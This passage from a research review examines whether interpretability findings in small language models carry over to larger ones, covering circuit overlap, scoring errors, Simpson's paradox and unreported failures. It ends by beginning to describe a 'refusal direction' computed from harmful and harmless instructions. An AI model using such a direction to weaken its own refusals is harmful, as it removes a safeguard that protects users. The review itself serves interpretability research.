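| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits mostly overlap less in larger models, but they are at least as interchangeable as those in small models, which suggests that the lower overlap does not reflect growing specialization. Even repeated extractions from the same band overlap less in larger models, so the highest overlap one could expect also falls with size. A decline in cross-scale overlap as the target model grows might reflect only this effect.

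A comparison that finds no functional difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. With one symbol, the model had to copy from the prompt, and with another, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of the ten, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, against 0.14 expected from their size alone, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in four-layer networks.

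The study shows that low overlap is not enough evidence that a transfer failed. It compares circuits within each model, so it doesn't establish that the five models copy in the same way.

It also identifies a source of false matches that gets worse with model size. Many papers score a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components, even those the search did not select. In Pythia-1.4B, the core found in all five conditions reached only 12% accuracy with its own connections but about 97% under the looser scoring, an inflation of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in Pythia-70M. Loose scoring could therefore most easily make an incomplete circuit look like a successful transfer in the largest models.

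### Correlations that depend on pooling model sizes

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many correlations in their data changed when they stopped pooling the five models. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in combined data can vanish or reverse within every group. In the invented example below, a researcher compares three pairs of circuits in each of three models. Each cell gives the pair's overlap and how well one circuit works on the other's inputs.

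| Model | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70, 81% | 0.75, 82% | 0.80, 83% | +1 |
| Medium | 0.50, 89% | 0.55, 90% | 0.60, 91% | +1 |
| Large | 0.30, 97% | 0.35, 98% | 0.40, 99% | +1 |
| All nine pairs | | | | −0.93 |

Within each model, circuits that overlap more work better on each other's inputs. Pooling the models reverses the correlation because the larger models have less overlap and better transfer, for reasons that may be unrelated.

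In the real data, the share of connections common to all conditions had a pooled correlation of 0.96 with the share of the model that the circuit took up, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the paradox in 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, and in 66 of 80 pairs of structural and representational measures (which describe the model's internal vectors).

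They recommend reporting both pooled and separate results, and name the study by Tigges and colleagues as one of those at risk. The warning applies when evidence from models of several sizes is pooled to claim that a property of circuits predicts transfer. It doesn't undermine that study's algorithm scores for indirect object identification, which were reported separately for each model.

### How a large model can hide a mechanism

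Redundancy, which Méloux and colleagues discuss as overdetermination, is one cause of misses. The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small are an example. Larger models have room for more backups. Consistent with this, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the core present in every condition kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but 14% in Pythia-1.4B. They caution that the difference could come from the extraction method rather than independent pathways.

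A large model may also spread a computation over more components. Suppose a search keeps only heads whose removal lowers the logit difference by at least 10%. In a small model, three heads contribute 30% of the logit difference each, and the search finds them all. In a large model, 20 heads contribute 4.5% each, so the search finds none of them, even though they also contribute 90% in total.

Finally, the tools that are practical to run on large models may be less accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their pruning method to edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which takes much less compute. The table gives the accuracy of each method's circuits on the copying task, for circuits of the same size. The last column shows how much larger the attribution circuits had to be to recover at least half of the model's performance.

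| Pythia model | Pruning | Attribution, same size | Attribution circuit size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 2 times |
| 410M | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

If a researcher used attribution to select a fixed number of connections, the copying circuit would seem to almost disappear as models grow, even though pruning finds a working circuit in every model. Tigges and colleagues avoided this error by enlarging each circuit until it recovered 80% of performance. But if attribution ranks connections less accurately in larger models, that could explain part of the growth in circuit size they reported.

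The effect on a persistence rate can be large. In the invented example below, researchers look for 100 mechanisms from a small model in a medium model and a large one. Both larger models contain 60 of the 100, and the false-match rate is 5% for each. Sensitivity is 90% in the medium model and 60% in the large one.

| Outcome | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Present and found | 54 | 36 |
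| Present but missed | 6 | 24 |
| Absent but reported | 2 | 2 |
| Absent and not reported | 38 | 38 |
| Apparent persistence rate | 56% | 38% |

Persistence seems to fall by 18 percentage points even though the mechanisms did not change. A failed transfer is also weaker evidence of absence in the large model, where 24 of the 62 failures (39%) are misses, compared with 6 of 44 (14%) in the medium model.

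Suppose the researchers suspect a problem and loosen their threshold in the large model, which raises sensitivity to 80% and the false-match rate to 20%. They find 48 of the mechanisms that are present and report 8 that are absent, so the apparent rate is again 56%. This matches the medium model's rate only because the two errors happen to balance, and one in seven of the reported matches is false. With good estimates of both error rates, researchers can correct the apparent rate instead of adjusting the search until the result looks plausible.

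Pooling would distort the rates further. If 80% of the tests of simple mechanisms used the medium model and 80% of the tests of complex ones used the large model, the original error rates would give apparent persistence rates of about 52% for simple mechanisms and 42% for complex ones, even if the true rate was 60% for both.

### Controls, from weakest to strongest

1. Run the search on copies of the large model with random weights. Any match there is false. Passing this control shows only that training made a difference, and Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar.
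2. Ablate randomly chosen components of the same number, type and layers, as Xu did. The random sets have to be plausible competitors. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random sets of connections, but those sets did not have to form a path from input to output, so many of them may have been unable to do anything.
3. Repeat the ablation on an unrelated task, and ablate that task's circuit as well. If either circuit damages both tasks equally, the match may consist of general machinery. Most of the circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* passed the matched-random control but not this one.
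4. Search a model whose circuit is already known. A tool called Tracr, for example, compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Researchers know what the search should find in such a model, so they can measure its sensitivity, which the other three controls can't provide. They can also estimate the false-match rate by searching for programs that the model doesn't contain.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied three strict tests to two Tracr circuits and four published circuits from trained transformers. They checked whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it leaves the rest of the model with no relevant information, and whether it is free of unnecessary connections. The Tracr circuits behaved as expected, but the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three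 tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections without loss, but it still reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections.

Transfer tests should therefore apply the same standard to both models. If a circuit fails a strict test in the small model where researchers discovered it, its failure on the same test in a larger model isn't evidence that the mechanism is absent there.

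A faulty circuit can also pass two of the three strict tests simply because there is too little data, since a circuit passes those tests when they detect no problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests pass a faulty circuit. The networks with known mechanisms, both the Tracr models and those trained on the two-rule task, are tiny, so the sensitivity measured in them may overstate the sensitivity in a model with billions of parameters.

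## Allowing for failed transfers that were never reported

Controls can improve only the transfer tests that researchers report. If researchers write up successful searches and abandon those that find nothing, the published success rate will be too high even if every published result is correct. The size of this error depends on the reporting ratio, which is how many times more likely researchers are to report a success than a failure.

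Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this ratio for interpretability, or any count of unreported transfer tests. Counting them would require a list of all the tests researchers started, whatever the outcome. Medical researchers can compile such lists because ethics committees approve many studies before they start. An interpretability researcher can download a second model and look for a circuit in it without approval, so an abandoned test usually leaves no public record.

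Unreported transfers bias the published success rate only if failures and successes go unreported at different rates. If researchers reported one in ten of each, the published rate would still be right on average. The available measurements of whether failures go unreported more often than successes come from other fields.

### Fields that can count their failures

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from TESS, a US programme that reviews researchers' proposals and runs the best ones on representative samples of American adults. Every experiment had passed this review, so the unpublished ones were not simply bad studies. Franco and colleagues searched for the resulting papers and, for more than 100 experiments where they found none, emailed the researchers.

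About 60% of the experiments that supported all or most of their hypotheses were published, compared with 20% of those that supported few or none. That gives a reporting ratio of about 3. Most of the loss happened before submission, since researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication.

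Franco and colleagues also classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought that such results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. Two had later used smaller and less representative samples and published papers that supported their original hypotheses. The equivalent in interpretability would be to fail to find a mechanism in one large model, find it in another, and report only the second result.

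Interpretability researchers can post a preprint or a forum article without an editor's approval, but this removes only the editorial filter. In the TESS data, most of the filtering happened when researchers decided whether to write up their results. They wrote up about 95% of strong results and 35% of null ones, a ratio of 2.7. Franco and colleagues also argue that bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere in social science, because people who have worked hard to obtain expensive data have more reason to publish whatever they find. Researchers can much more easily abandon a quick search of a downloaded model.

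Studies of medical research suggest a similar or smaller ratio. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009) combined 48 studies, most of them medical, that tracked research projects to publication. In the 12 that followed projects from the beginning, the odds of publication were 2.78 times as high for positive results as for others. In the four that followed manuscripts after submission to a journal, the odds ratio was only 1.06, so here too most of the selection happened before submission.

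The reporting ratio is smaller than the odds ratio of 2.78. For example, if journals publish 40% of non-positive studies, that odds ratio implies that they publish 65% of positive ones, which is a reporting ratio of 1.6. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* lists publication rates from which the ratio for positive against negative results can be calculated directly. In seven of its cohorts, this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 3.7, with a median of 1.7. The highest value comes from a cohort with only 16 negative studies.

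Comparing ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, gives a much larger reporting ratio. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. If selective reporting were the only difference between the two groups, the ratio would have to be about 30, ten times the figure from TESS. More likely, flexible analysis also turned some null results in the ordinary papers into positive ones, and the two groups tested different kinds of hypothesis.

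### The nearest evidence from machine learning

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

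That figure reflects lenient testing as well as selective reporting. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared their network with a weak version of it, such as one slowed by needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger methods, and the neural network did worse in seven. Weak baselines produce false positives here, as a high false-match rate does in transfer tests.

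To examine reporting separately, they compared two groups of papers. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage in speed or cost, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. The other group was 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers in the field know to be slower than standard methods at this job. Only 8% of these mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere.

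The ratio of 80% to 8% is about 10, but this is probably too high. A paper had to compare speeds somewhere to enter the first group, but not the second. Among papers that made the comparison, 80% in the first group and five of seven (71%) in the second put it in the abstract. Some researchers in the second group may also never have measured the speed, since they already knew the answer.

These papers left out one unfavorable result from a published study, whereas most researchers with null results in the TESS data abandoned the whole study. Both can happen with transfer tests. Someone who tests five large models and finds the mechanism in four may publish a paper about only those four, and counting papers would not reveal the failed test.

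### How interpretability researchers describe their own field

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers could post negative results, replications and partial results, and comment on them at any time. They say much of this material already exists in chat servers, social media threads and private correspondence, where newcomers struggle to find it. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, and researchers with deadlines put new papers first. The platform would therefore publicly credit people for replications and negative results that never became papers.

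Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much goes unreported. The platform also has no users yet, which they name as its main limitation. But if they are right about where failures end up, the reporting ratio depends on who is reading. A well-connected researcher may have heard that a circuit wasn't found in a certain model, while someone who relies on papers sees only the successes.

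Lan and colleagues open with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a small network. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. A researcher who had looked for either mechanism in a larger model and failed to find it could not have known whether the larger model worked differently or the original explanation was flawed.

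Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, says researchers rarely rerun published experiments on new models because a rerun is unlikely to become a full publication, and experienced researchers have better uses for their time. Published code is often incomplete or uses different settings from those in the paper, and some teams release none. Once a working replication exists, the group expects a rerun on a new model to cost between nothing and $5,000, depending on the paper. Writing up the results can take longer than the engineering.

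Most of the group's examples concern behavior, such as whether a monitor can still follow a model's written reasoning, rather than internal mechanisms. The obstacles it describes also apply to successes, since a rerun that confirms an old result on a new model is no easier to publish than one that fails in an uninteresting way. These obstacles reduce the number of reported transfer tests, but they don't necessarily raise the reporting ratio.

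One replicator's experience gives a rough idea of how much of the published record is wrong. In *zroe1's shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, zroe1 describes trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. One looked "mostly false", with good statistics that depended on a very specific evaluation setup. But zroe1 declines to name the papers, so nobody else can check. zroe1 is more optimistic in a later post about plans for a replication team, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, and expects most replications to find at most two very minor problems. zroe1 argues there that influential papers are seldom plainly wrong, but that researchers have an incentive to build papers around their successes and bury the limitations. If so, the published rate of successful transfer could be too high even if most published transfers are real.

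### Failures that do get published

Some papers do report failed or partly failed transfers. Shao and colleagues reported that they could not predict the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 medium from that of GPT-2 small, and Yin and Steinhardt reported that induction heads lose most of their role in few-shot learning as models grow. Both papers also made a positive contribution, a new method in the first and a rival type of head in the second.

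*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a result closer to a pure failed transfer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the next line. Suppressing those features and adding one for another word changed the rhyme, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

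Jacopin repeated the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. To find the features, Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks related to sparse autoencoders. There were seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the results depended on which part of the original claim was under test:

| Claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Found in all seven combinations, but strong enough to change the text in only two |
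| That position is the line break | Not found: it was the last token before the rhyme word in six combinations, and one token earlier in the seventh |
| Features for the planned rhyme are active at the line break | Not found: such features were no more common there than in the middle of a line |

The effect therefore had a single sharp peak across positions, as in Claude, but in a different place. Random features also had their greatest effect just before the rhyme word, though it was far smaller. Jacopin concludes that the peak's location mostly reflects where any intervention can most influence the next word.

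To make any plan easier to detect, Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. In one version of Gemma 2, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't follow it. In a last experiment, which used no transcoder, Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

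This transfer ran from a large model to small ones, so it doesn't test persistence. If the small models don't plan, only the larger model has the planning mechanism, which lowers coverage. Jacopin can't establish that they don't plan, and describes planning as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

The history of the work suggests that failures may be hard to count partly because it takes more effort to show convincingly that a mechanism didn't transfer than to show that it did. Jacopin's first attempt at the whole-line experiment used one poem and 20 lines per condition, which couldn't have distinguished a complete absence of planning from an effect in nearly 40% of lines. After a reviewer asked about this, Jacopin reran the experiment with 8,640 lines. A researcher who had seen a large effect in the first 20 lines could have stopped much sooner.

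Secondly, a paper can report the same result as a success. An earlier paper by Jacopin described similar measurements on two of these models as replicating the original figure, although the peak was already in the wrong place. Someone who classified each result by the paper's own description would have recorded a successful transfer then and a partial failure now.

### When a failure is easier to publish than a success

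The reporting ratio could also be below 1. Once several papers have reported that a circuit recurs across model sizes, a clear break with scale would be more surprising than another confirmation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a paper by Hanna and Ameisen that Jacopin cites, reports a difference between small and large models as its main finding, and it appeared in 2026 at ICLR, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Conferences have also begun to invite reports of failures. Jacopin wrote the first version for a special track on reproducibility at BlackboxNLP 2026, an interpretability workshop.

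But not every failed transfer is a discovery of this kind. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. Many failed transfers belong in the last group, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a mechanism that is there. A researcher who discovers what the large model does instead can publish that, but one who knows only that the induction template returned nothing may well move on without reporting it.

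The overall ratio then depends on the mix of explained and unexplained failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers report 60% of successes, 80% of explained failures and 10% of unexplained ones. If half of all failures are explained, they report 45% of failures and the ratio is 1.3. If only a fifth are explained, they report 24% and the ratio is 2.5. In both cases the published success rate is too high, even though explained failures are more likely to be reported than successes.

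The ratio probably also changes over time. The first report that a circuit recurs in a larger model is more newsworthy than the tenth, so the bias towards success may be strongest in the early papers on a mechanism.

### Correcting a published rate

If r is the reporting ratio, the correction takes three steps:

published odds = reported successes ÷ reported failures

corrected odds = published odds ÷ r

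corrected success rate = corrected odds ÷ (1 + corrected odds)

Suppose 18 of 20 published transfer tests succeeded, so the published odds of success are 18 ÷ 2 = 9. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the small number of tests but assumes that the tests are independent and that r is exactly right.

| Reporting ratio | Corrected odds | Corrected success rate | 95% interval |
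|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (failures easier to report) | 18 | 95% | 81–99% |
| 1 (no bias) | 9 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 3 (as in TESS) | 3 | 75% | 42–96% |
| 9 (close to the raw figure for fluid equations) | 1 | 50% | 19–90% |

These rates imply a fairly small number of unreported failures. If researchers reported every success, a ratio of 3 means that four failures went unreported, and a ratio of 9 means that 16 did, which is a plausible number of abandoned searches across a whole field.

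The same arithmetic works on real studies in the TESS data. About 41% of the experiments had strong results and 22% had null results, so strong results made up 65% of these two groups combined. Among the published experiments in these two groups, the share was about 85%. Dividing the odds of a strong result among the published experiments by 3 brings the share back to 65%.

The correction fails if the literature contains no failures, because the published odds of success are infinite and dividing them by 3 changes nothing. Starting from a cautious estimate of the published rate works better. If 20 out of 20 tests succeeded, the data are compatible with a published rate as low as 86% (a one-sided 95% limit). Dividing the corresponding odds by 3 gives a corrected rate of 67%.

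The corrected figure is still only the apparent success rate, so errors in the search remain to be dealt with. With s for sensitivity and f for the false-match rate, as before:

share of mechanisms present = (corrected success rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.2, a corrected success rate of 75% becomes 79%. If f is 0.5 instead, it becomes 62.5%. A reader has to undo the reporting bias first, because reporting depends on what the search seemed to find and not on what was there. Neither step accounts for how researchers chose the mechanisms, so the result describes the kinds of mechanism they studied and not all the mechanisms in the small model.

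The studies that followed whole projects mostly give ratios between 1 and 4, and no evidence from interpretability rules out a ratio below 1. A range of 1 to 3 seems a reasonable default, with 0.5 and 9 as extremes. For 18 successes in 20 reports, the default range gives a success rate of 75% to 90%, which still supports the conclusion that most of these searches succeed. That conclusion would be much less secure if 12 of the 20 had succeeded, because a ratio of 3 would lower the success rate from the published 60% to 33%.

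### Why the published papers can't reveal the ratio

A published success rate of 90% fits a true rate of 90% if successes and failures are equally likely to be reported, 75% if successes are three times as likely to be reported, or 50% if they are nine times as likely. Collecting more papers would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these explanations, because the published rate alone can't determine both the true rate and the reporting ratio.

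Statisticians can sometimes detect unreported results when they have more than a count of successes. A funnel plot graphs each study's estimated effect against the study's precision. Estimates from small studies scatter more widely around the true effect than those from large studies, so an unbiased literature forms a symmetrical funnel. If researchers withhold disappointing results, the small studies with weak effects will be missing and the funnel will be lopsided. A small-study regression checks for the same asymmetry by testing whether less precise studies report larger effects.

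Song and colleagues applied both methods to their own collection and found no significant asymmetry, but two of their four groups contained only four studies each, too few to detect much. Franco and colleagues point out that funnel plots can change with the measure of precision, and that they assume the studies measured comparable outcomes.

Selection models go further and describe the filter mathematically. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, built one for papers that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Accuracy should rise with the number of patients, or at least not fall, but in this literature the larger studies report lower accuracy. Their model is:

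measured accuracy = A + α × n^β + error

Here n is the number of patients, A is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow, and α and β are negative, so expected accuracy rises towards A as n grows. The error is positive on average because researchers tune their models to the test data. Researchers publish only if the measured accuracy exceeds some threshold. This threshold inflates the published results of small studies the most, because their errors vary more. That pattern makes it possible to estimate A without knowing the threshold.

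Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates with later, larger studies. For Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, the accuracy in the later study fell within the model's 95% interval. For autism, the later accuracy was 75%, below the interval of 80% to 93%. The method therefore doesn't always work, even with suitable data.

The literature on transfer across scale seldom meets the requirements of these methods, the first of which is a common effect size. Some papers report changes in logit difference, while others report accuracy, circuit overlap or the share of performance that a circuit recovers, and there is no agreed way to convert between these measures. Many papers give only a judgement that the mechanism is or isn't present.

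Standard errors are the next problem, because many circuit papers study a single training run of each model. A researcher can make the uncertainty over prompts as small as desired by generating more sentences, as Wang and colleagues did with 100,000. This makes a measurement on one model more precise, but it doesn't show how the result would vary between models. In a different literature, *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means choosing which models, or which parts of a model, handle an input. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much their results varied between seeds.

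These methods also assume that studies are independent, but many papers study the same few circuits in the same few model families. If the first few successes encouraged other researchers to choose those circuits, the later papers are also not a fresh sample.

Even a complete set of effect sizes and standard errors could mislead, because model size may affect both. Large models are expensive to run, so researchers may test them on fewer prompts and get less precise results. If a mechanism also matters less in larger models, the less precise studies will tend to show weaker effects, and the funnel plot will be lopsided even if researchers reported every result. If it matters more, those studies will tend to show stronger effects, which is the pattern publication bias usually produces. Separate plots for each model size would avoid this problem, but few mechanisms have been studied often enough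 at any one size to make a plot useful.

Information about the ratio therefore has to come from outside the published papers, and the easiest source is probably the researchers themselves. Somebody could ask everyone who has published a circuit in a small model which other models they tried, what they found and whether they reported it, much as Franco and colleagues did with the missing TESS experiments. The answers would depend on memory and on who replied, but they would be the first direct evidence of how many failed transfers interpretability researchers have left unreported.

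## Comparing with studies that count every component or model pair

Some studies avoid unreported failures because the researchers decided which comparisons to count before they knew which would succeed. They compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, or tried the same transfer between every pair on a list of models, and included the failures in the total.

### Every neuron in five models

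The best-known count of this kind is from 2024. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues took five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in seed, and five of GPT-2 small. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and checked, for every neuron in one of them, whether the other four had a neuron that was active on the same inputs. Their score for a neuron was:

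excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any random mixture of a layer's neurons)

The second term estimates how good the best match would be if individual neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

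The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, for example, a neuron responded to the letter on its own and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to medical text or to a token's position.

These numbers are not enough to determine whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. GPT-2 medium had a much lower share of them than GPT-2 small, but so did Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

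### How the share changes with training and size

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three-quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at a later one. The threshold affected the share far more than the amount of training did. At three-quarters, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues used only 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately.

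The share doesn't grow steadily in every model. Dravid and colleagues compared two seeds of Pythia-160M and counted all mutual closest matches, however weak the correlation. They found 97 matches before training, 5,192 after 2 billion tokens, 2,905 after 21 billion and 3,156 at the end of training.

They also repeated the count at five sizes, which helps with the question that Gurnee and colleagues left open.

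| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 13% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

The matches before training are false, and their number doesn't grow steadily with size. After training, the number of matches is roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.68. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about 4.8 times as many matches, and the share of neurons that match falls by about half. Between different model families, with up to about 30 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.5 to 0.7.

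### Why so few matching neurons is compatible with continuity

Both counts compare models of about the same size, so they don't measure how many of a small model's neurons exist in a larger one. They can still serve as an upper limit on the match rate to expect between sizes, like the overlap between repeated extractions of one circuit. This relies on Gurnee and colleagues' assumption that a new seed was the smallest change they could make. If 4% of a small model's neurons had a match in another seed and 3% had one in a larger model, the larger model would contain most of the neurons that could reasonably be expected to match.

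A falling share is also compatible with complete persistence. Dravid and colleagues explain their results with a theory in which the most important features take priority, as they do in Huang and colleagues' theory. Each of these features gets a neuron largely to itself, and only those neurons match across networks. A larger network has more such neurons, but their number grows more slowly than the network. All of the small network's matchable features would therefore persist in the larger one, even as the share of neurons that match shrinks. Dravid and colleagues haven't tested this prediction by directly comparing a small model with a large one.

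The more basic problem is that a neuron may be the wrong thing to count. Suppose two networks represent the same 16 unrelated features. The first gives each feature its own neuron. The second spreads every feature evenly over 16 neurons, so each neuron responds to an equal mixture of all 16. The correlation between any neuron in the first network and any neuron in the second is 1 ÷ √16, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, no neurons match, although the networks contain the same information and a linear map converts one into the other. Gurnee and colleagues took their low figure as further evidence that individual neurons are not the right unit for most of a network's behaviour.

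### Dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with this by finding features that are spread over many neurons. Two features match if their directions are similar enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The most thorough recent count is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none.

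Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their less frequent activation. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other dictionaries, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the model's internal space in every dictionary. The dictionaries seem to have divided that region differently.

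All 96 dictionaries describe a single language model, so the 25% that fail to reappear reflect disagreement between repeated uses of the same method. That disagreement would also lower any match rate between a small and a large model.

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the set-up:

- **Dictionary size.** Peng and colleagues matched 91.8% of features between seeds with dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of only 15 features.
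- **Matching rule.** *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B. It also used a threshold of 0.7, but a feature had to pass twice, once for the direction that detects it and once for the direction that writes it back. Gerasimov and colleagues checked only the second.
- **Training time.** In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of matches between seeds rose as the dictionaries trained for longer. It reached about 20% with 16,384 features and a strict threshold of 0.9.

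Comparisons between different language models are rarer. Son and colleagues reported the overall similarity of paired features in their two Gemma-2 models, but not the share that matched. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features from separate dictionaries paired afterwards. Part of that gain may come from the joint training, which favors features that work in all four models.

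A poor match between individual features can also disappear after a simple correction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied dictionaries trained on one seed of a small model to another seed, and they failed badly. After a single rotation, learned from one batch of text, the dictionaries explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the internal layers of the Pythia model. A rotation can't stretch space or create new information, so this match is much harder to dismiss than one that depends on a flexible non-linear map.

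### One type of head in 36 models

Trott followed one type of component through many models instead of comparing every component in a few. This was possible because van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained nine new seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott used four of those sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), or 36 models in total.

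Trott measured every head's average attention to the previous token at 16 points in training, while the model read ten short stories. Each model's highest score was then used to plot how this kind of attention developed. The curves rose at about the same time in all the models, after around 2 billion tokens. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves from models of the same size and 0.95 between curves from models of different sizes. In larger models the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

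The heads' positions varied much more. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A researcher who required heads to be in the same position would have recorded failures to match between models that differ only in seed.

Trott could not have left a model out of this study because of an awkward result, but had deliberately picked a simple, useful head type. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 training steps, and any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

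Trott measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they do. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found an attention pattern that recurred across model sizes without being important for the task, which was to complete sequences such as AAABAAA. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model had heads that attended mainly to the odd one out, here the B, and on average 47% of a model's heads fitted this profile closely enough to count. Yet when they removed the 30% of heads that fitted it best, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than after removing the same number of random heads.

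### Three tools carried between 110 pairs of models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for continuity among these studies. It tests whether three interpretability tools transfer from each of 11 models to each of the others. The models come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. About half of the 110 ordered pairs run from a smaller model to a larger one.

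One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request. The procedure for this tool was:

1. In the source model, average the internal vectors for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction.
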